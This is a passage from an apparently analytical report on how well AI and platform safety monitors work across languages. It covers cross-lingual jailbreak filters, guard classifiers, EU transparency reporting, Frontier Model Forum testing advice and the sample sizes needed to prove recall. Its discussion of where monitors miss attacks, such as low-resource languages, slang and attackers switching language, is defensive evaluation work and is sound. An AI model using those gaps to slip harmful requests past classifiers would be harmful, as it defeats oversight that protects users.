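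The best evidence on prompts written or edited by native speakers comes from the Indonesian benchmark IndoSafety. The classifier missed about 5% of its prompts, and about 3% of the 1,316 that concerned regional sensitivities. But the benchmark has no matching harmless prompts. When Aziz and colleagues added harmless prompts from their main dataset, the best balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless prompts let through) was about 90% for Qwen and Gemma and 71% for Llama. Differences in style between the two sources could again explain some of that accuracy.

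### Matching prompts to known English attacks

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested a method that needs no training at all. They collected 13,811 English prompts that try to get a model to break its rules, and stored an embedding of each. When a new prompt arrives in any language, the filter embeds it and finds the closest match:

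s(x) = max f(x) · c, over every stored prompt c

The filter blocks the prompt if this similarity passes a threshold. The researchers tested it on English prompts and on machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic.

| Test set | Recall in English | Recall in the three other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection-safety (source of the stored prompts) | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Safe-guard-prompt-injection | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
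| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

All of these figures are for a false-positive rate of 1%. Recall was 78% to 92% on only one of the first two sets, although the paper describes both as standard attacks that the method handles well. On the other set, the filter caught at most about a quarter of the English attacks, even though the stored prompts came from the training half of the same collection. Recall was below 10% on Aegis, which covers many kinds of harmful content.

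Language affected recall much less than the choice of test did. On Aegis, English had the lowest recall of any language. Most Aegis prompts didn't closely resemble anything on the list, so a perfect translation would not have helped.

Alanova and colleagues also report that the filter, using a threshold of 0.66 in every language, prevented 96% of otherwise successful attacks on the first set. Judging by their other tables, the filter at this threshold also blocked about 80% of the set's harmless English prompts and between 29% and 55% of its harmless translated ones.

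The method is still useful against copies of a known attack, because an operator can add a new English example to the list in minutes. The study included no low-resource language, so it is unknown how well this would work in Amharic. LionGuard 2's poor performance in Tamil shows that an embedding model can fail badly in a single language.

### Comparing the methods

These six projects used different tests, so their scores can't be ranked against each other. Their requirements and evidence are easier to compare.

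| Method | Data needed | Languages reached | Evidence from text by native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST | 30,000 English examples, machine-translated into 12 languages | 100 supported; results for 11 low-resource languages without safety training | F1 of 81.8 on locally labelled Indian-language text |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 1.26 million machine-written or machine-translated examples | 46 in training; results for 17 | None for an African language |
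| LionGuard 2 | 26,207 texts, mostly local comments | English and Singlish, Chinese, Malay and, partly, Tamil | 391 cases; good in Malay and Chinese, moderate in Tamil |
| OmniGuard | 2,800 English examples, machine-translated; access to activations | 53 natural languages | 68.7% accuracy on Thai tweets |
| Aziz and colleagues | 400 examples in each of ten languages, 64 in each new one; access to activations | 23, including six low-resource | About 5% of IndoSafety's harmful prompts missed |
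| Matching to English | 13,811 English attacks | Four, none low-resource | None |

Recalibrating a probe is the obvious first step for a developer with access to the model's activations, because it needs the fewest new examples and shows which languages need more work. An operator without that access could start with a small multilingual guard such as CREST, but would have to measure its false alarms in each language.

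Neither approach supplies local knowledge. There is no particular reason to expect a harmfulness direction learned from translated English attacks to detect "Clean the cockroaches" as a call for genocide. LionGuard 2 is the only one of the six built mainly on text written by local people, and its gain from 45.3 to 81.5 shows how much that can help when harmful content is expressed in slang. Forum comments are easy to collect in Singapore but much harder to collect for a language with little online text.

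Most of the evidence for low-resource languages depends on machine translation. None of the six papers reports a result on harmful text written by speakers of Amharic, Burmese or Hausa, so an operator would have to collect such text before relying on any of these methods in those languages.

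## Rules and proposals for testing monitors language by language

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires the largest ones to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. This leaves out most of the world's languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Hausa. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a proposal for frontier models in July 2026 that could cover any language but is voluntary.

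### What platforms must report

Article 15 of the Act requires all but the smallest online services to report on their moderation at least once a year, including the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Under Article 42, very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must report every six months and break down their moderator numbers and accuracy figures by official language.

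At first each platform chose its own format for its transparency reports. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (European Commission, 2024) introduced a common spreadsheet, and platforms published the first reports in that format in February 2026. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared these first reports from the eight largest social media platforms. The spreadsheet has fields for accuracy (the share of all decisions that were right), precision and recall. Outsiders never had recall figures for Facebook in Myanmar or Ethiopia.

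Many platforms did not follow the instructions. Facebook and Instagram reported on all 24 official languages, LinkedIn on 22 and X on seven, though a later passage in the study lists LinkedIn as reporting by country instead. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown at all. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language, because a figure for Germany mixes posts in German with posts in Arabic or Amharic. Checkstep, which sells moderation software, notes that under the official guidance a platform can't simply infer the language from where the user is.

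### High accuracy and almost no recall

The study gives only overall figures for each platform, but these already show that accuracy is a poor measure of how well a monitor catches violations. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall for its users' content. If both figures describe the same items, about 1.1% of those items broke the rules, and software that flagged nothing would have been just as accurate.

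The share of rule-breaking items in a test follows from the three measures:

share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The term in brackets is the number of errors, both misses and false alarms, per rule-breaking item. The fifth column below shows the results of this formula for the platforms' figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items breaking the rules |
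|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 75% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | over 100% |

The platforms with the highest recall seem to have tested their software mostly on rule-breaking content. Far fewer than 96% of TikTok uploads break its rules, so TikTok probably measured recall on items that its software or users had already flagged, which leaves out harmful posts that nobody noticed. Facebook's 52% is lower but may well be more realistic. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of items, because that combination is impossible. They may be averages over different categories, which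 could distort the other rows too.

YouTube's recall is also hard to take literally, since it would mean that the software misses 99.85% of violations. Trujillo and colleagues do not explain the figure. YouTube reported 99.96% recall for adverts, so the two figures may be based on different definitions.

Accuracy could hide a large gap between languages. Suppose that in each of two languages, 0.1% of posts are harmful and 96% of a monitor's flags are correct. If the monitor has 90% recall in one language and 10% in the other, its accuracy is 99.99% in the first and 99.91% in the second. Both would be reported as 100% if rounded to whole percentages, as Facebook's figures appear to be.

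Older measures also don't count harmful posts that were left up. In a report that predates the common spreadsheet, X measured its error rate by how many users appealed against removals and how many of them won, which leaves out harmful posts that X failed to remove. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a worldwide average precision of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram. These figures don't show how much harmful content Meta missed or how well it did in any one language.

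### Sixty-nine moderators for German and one for Bulgarian

The same X report, which covers April to September, shows how unevenly a platform can divide its moderators among languages. Of 1,275 moderators, 1,117 had English as their primary working language, 69 had German and one had Bulgarian. Polish was listed only as a secondary language, for one moderator. Twelve of the EU's 24 official languages, including Dutch, Swedish, Estonian and Maltese, were not listed at all. X said it had hired for the languages most common in the reports its moderators review, so a language whose speakers rarely report posts gets few moderators.

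*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, a study of these reports, found that YouTube, Meta and TikTok had moderators for nearly all official EU languages, but X, LinkedIn and Snapchat had "several language blind spots", according to The Media Leader's account. The study also compared the number of moderators with the amount of content in each language and found substantial disparities. Even TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024).

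Moderator headcounts are hard to compare because a person who knows three languages can be counted three times. Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English, and YouTube listed 6,024 as "language-agnostic" without explaining the term.

Moderation depends more on software as staff numbers fall. TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in August 2026, and it made 94.1% of its removals in the first half of 2026 without human review, according to Social Media Today.

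### Why Amharic and Burmese fall outside the duty

Article 42 covers the service a platform offers in the EU, broken down by "each applicable official language of the Member States", as quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. This includes Maltese, which has roughly half a million speakers, but not Amharic, which has tens of millions, even when the post is made in the EU. Arabic and Russian are also excluded, although both have large communities in the EU.

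Platforms could report on other languages voluntarily, but most give moderator counts only for EU languages. The eight platforms submitted 630 million entries to the Act's public database of moderation decisions for the second half of 2025, but *Trading nuance for scale?* points out that they don't have to state the language of the content. A researcher therefore can't use the database to count, for example, the posts that Facebook removed in Amharic.

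Lawmakers could extend the duty to every language with more than a set number of posts in the EU. This would add Arabic and probably Amharic, and would push platforms to record the language of each post. But it would still leave out posts written in Yangon for readers in Mandalay, because the Act covers only the service in the EU.

The Act also sets no minimum recall, so a platform can meet its reporting duty while disclosing that it misses nearly everything it should catch. Very large platforms do have separate duties to assess and reduce risks, and auditors check their compliance every year. The Commission's list of services that publish these reports includes shops, social networks, search engines and pornography sites, but no stand-alone AI chatbot.

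### Three tiers of languages

The Frontier Model Forum's brief is about tests for two dangers: cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It acknowledges that no developer can test more than 7,000 languages in depth and suggests three tiers:

1. Full testing capability for high-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, the presence of dangerous groups, variety of scripts and language families, and available resources.
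2. Basic capability for additional languages.
3. A minimum safety floor for low-resource languages, along with targeted research.

The brief does not name the languages in each tier or give a recall figure for the floor. Including available resources among the criteria favors languages that already have good data, where monitors tend to work best. That might be sensible for a test of ordinary use, but it is a poor guide to misuse because attackers can choose their language. The Forum therefore recommends covering more languages in tests of deliberate attacks.

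Its advice on scoring is more concrete. Developers should report results separately by language, dialect, type of harm and test method, and show how often the human raters disagreed. They should also check an LLM judge against people in each language before trusting it. The joint testing exercise's results in Japanese and Telugu support the latter recommendation.

The Forum thinks a translated English test is not enough, because the danger of an answer depends on where the user lives. The same biological advice gives an attacker more help in a country with weak controls on dangerous materials. The Forum also wants developers to measure how much a model adds to what someone could already find in the same language. If little technical material exists in Amharic, a fluent answer in Amharic may help an attacker more than the same answer in English, where more material is already available.

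Finding people to write and grade such tests is very difficult because each language needs someone who is both a native speaker and an expert in, say, nuclear chemistry. Export control laws may restrict who can handle the questions, and every translator, translation service or labelling website that handles them could leak them. This makes it risky to send English prompts through an outside translation service, the cheap method that most multilingual benchmarks use. The Forum suggests working with national AI safety institutes, which could bring together local experts and provide secure facilities.

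Existing tests leave much of this undone. The brief cites AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 areas of harm in English, French and Chinese. MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, but no African languages.

### Testing the model without its classifiers

The Forum says it is unclear whether safety gets worse outside English because the model fails, the classifiers around it fail, or both. It therefore recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. The invented figures below illustrate why, using the same harmful requests in each language, first with the classifiers off and then with them on.

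| | Harmful answers, model alone | Harmful answers, finished product | Share stopped by classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 0.5% | 90% |
| Language B | 30% | 3% | 90% |
| Language C | 5% | 3% | 40% |

A test of the finished product alone gives B and C the same score. In B, the classifiers work as well as in English, but the developer needs to improve the model's refusals. In C, the model refuses as reliably as in English, but the classifiers miss more than half of what gets past it. Most of the multilingual safety results in system cards come from tests of the model alone, which would not detect the weak classifiers in C.

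Separate testing is hard in practice when the model refuses nearly everything. If it fails to refuse 5% of requests, collecting 59 harmful answers takes about 1,180 requests. A developer can avoid making so many requests by running the classifiers on ready-made harmful exchanges, including ones from an unguarded model. This measures the classifiers directly, although the exchanges may differ from those a determined attacker would produce.

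### The New Delhi commitments

Five months before the brief, leading AI companies and Indian developers made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at a summit in India. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the commitments covered multilingual and contextual evaluations and research on how people use AI, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026). Fortune (2026) described them as voluntary.

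Accounts differ on how much the companies promised. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the language provision a clear but nonbinding requirement to run multilingual evaluations, and credits years of research and advocacy for it. The Frontier Model Forum describes the provision more cautiously, as recognizing the need to strengthen multilingual capabilities and develop evaluations for under-represented languages. Under either account, a company that runs no evaluations in Amharic, for example, faces criticism at most.

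| | Digital Services Act | Frontier Model Forum brief | New Delhi commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Industry advice | Voluntary pledge |
| Who it concerns | Very large platforms in the EU | Developers testing for weapons and cyber risks | AI companies that joined |
| Languages | 24 official EU languages | Any, in three tiers | Under-represented languages |
| Evidence | Accuracy, precision, recall and number of moderators | Separate results for each language, for both model and product | Multilingual and contextual evaluations |

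### How many examples would prove it

A developer can put a number on the safety floor that the Forum leaves open. If a monitor's true recall is R, the chance that it catches all of n independent harmful items is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 95%, a tester needs n large enough that a worse monitor would have less than a 5% chance of catching everything:

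0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4

The answer is 59 items. Showing a recall of 99% takes about five times as many.

| Recall to be shown | Items if the monitor may miss none | The same for 100 languages | Items if it may miss up to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 2,900 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 5,900 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 29,900 | 628 |

The shortest test fails many good monitors. A monitor with a true recall of 99% would catch all 59 items only 55% of the time, so a developer with such a monitor in each of 100 languages should expect it to fail in about 45. With 124 items and two misses allowed, the same monitor passes 87% of the time. The tests also pass some bad monitors. If true recall is just under 95% in 20 languages, the monitor will pass in about one of them by chance.

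Exposing a bad monitor takes far fewer test items. A monitor with 50% recall has a one in 1,024 chance of catching ten harmful items in a row. A developer could start with ten harmful items in every language and spend the rest of the budget on the languages where the monitor does well. Many of the systems tested in African languages would have failed that first test.

These numbers assume that the items are independent and representative. Fifty-nine rewordings of ten scenarios may be no better than ten items if the monitor treats every version of a scenario alike, and catching all ten shows only that recall is at least 74%. A result on items translated from English holds only for translations. A single overall result can also hide a weak category. Testing chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber content separately at the 95% level takes 295 items per language, or 29,500 for 100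 languages.

A large developer could afford the labour. If writing or translating an item and having a second speaker check it takes half an hour in total, at $50 an hour, the 5,900 items would cost about $150,000 and the 29,900 items about $750,000. Weapons experts would charge far more, and for some languages a developer might not find one at all. The tests also need harmless examples to measure false alarms, but those are easy to collect.

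Platforms have to find real harmful posts instead of writing them. If 0.1% of posts are harmful, a platform would have to sample about 59,000 at random to find 59 harmful ones. One person reading 1,000 posts a day would need 59 working days for one language. Searching only among posts that users reported or software flagged would be quicker, but it would have the same problem as TikTok's figures.

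### What to do when a language fails

If a monitor fails the test in a language, the operator has four main options until the monitor improves. Each has a downside for people who speak that language, almost all of whom want nothing harmful.

Human reviewers can understand slang and context that the monitor misses, provided the operator can find people who know the language and the local situation. But reading 100,000 messages a day in one language would take 100 reviewers at the pace above, so the operator still needs a way to choose what they see, and a monitor that has just failed is a bad way to choose. The operator could instead send them a random sample, everything from new accounts, or any post that is spreading fast. If a language has only one moderator, like Bulgarian at X, nobody would be reviewing at night. Speakers would wait longer for an answer or for a post to appear, and strangers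 would read more of their messages.

Machine-translating the text and scanning it again is faster and needs no local staff. This should work better on long technical text than on hate speech. In Chala's audit, Perspective missed most hate speech even with human translations. The translator's mistakes cause false alarms for speakers, especially when a harmless local idiom sounds violent in English. The operator would also have to test the translator and monitor together on 59 new items, because a good score in English doesn't show that the pair works in Amharic.

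An operator can also keep the service running but switch off its riskier functions. It could let a chatbot answer questions in Oromo while stopping an agent from sending money or running code without a person's approval. Functions are easier to block than topics, because software can recognize a payment command even if the monitor doesn't understand Oromo well enough to recognize a dangerous biology question. Oromo speakers get a less useful product for the same price. Those who also know English can switch languages to get the full version, so the restriction mainly affects people who know only Oromo.

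Refusing service in a language stops the most harm but also hurts its speakers the most. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the operator turns away 999 harmless requests to block it. Losing access to a social network can itself be dangerous, as it would have been in wartime Ethiopia, where people relied on Facebook for news. The block may also fail, because software has difficulty identifying the language when a message mixes two, and anyone determined can translate a request into a language the service accepts. Some speakers will move to an openly available model with no monitor. The operator also stops receiving the everyday text in that language that it needs to set a threshold and try again.

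For an AI agent, restricting functions looks like the best first step, because it limits the damage from a harmful request that the monitor misses while still letting people use the agent. A platform has fewer functions to restrict, so it would have to rely more on reviewers and on slowing the spread of posts that nobody has checked. In both cases, the restriction should come with a date for retesting the monitor. Without one, an operator has little reason to pay for better monitoring in a language that brings in little money, and a temporary measure could last for years.
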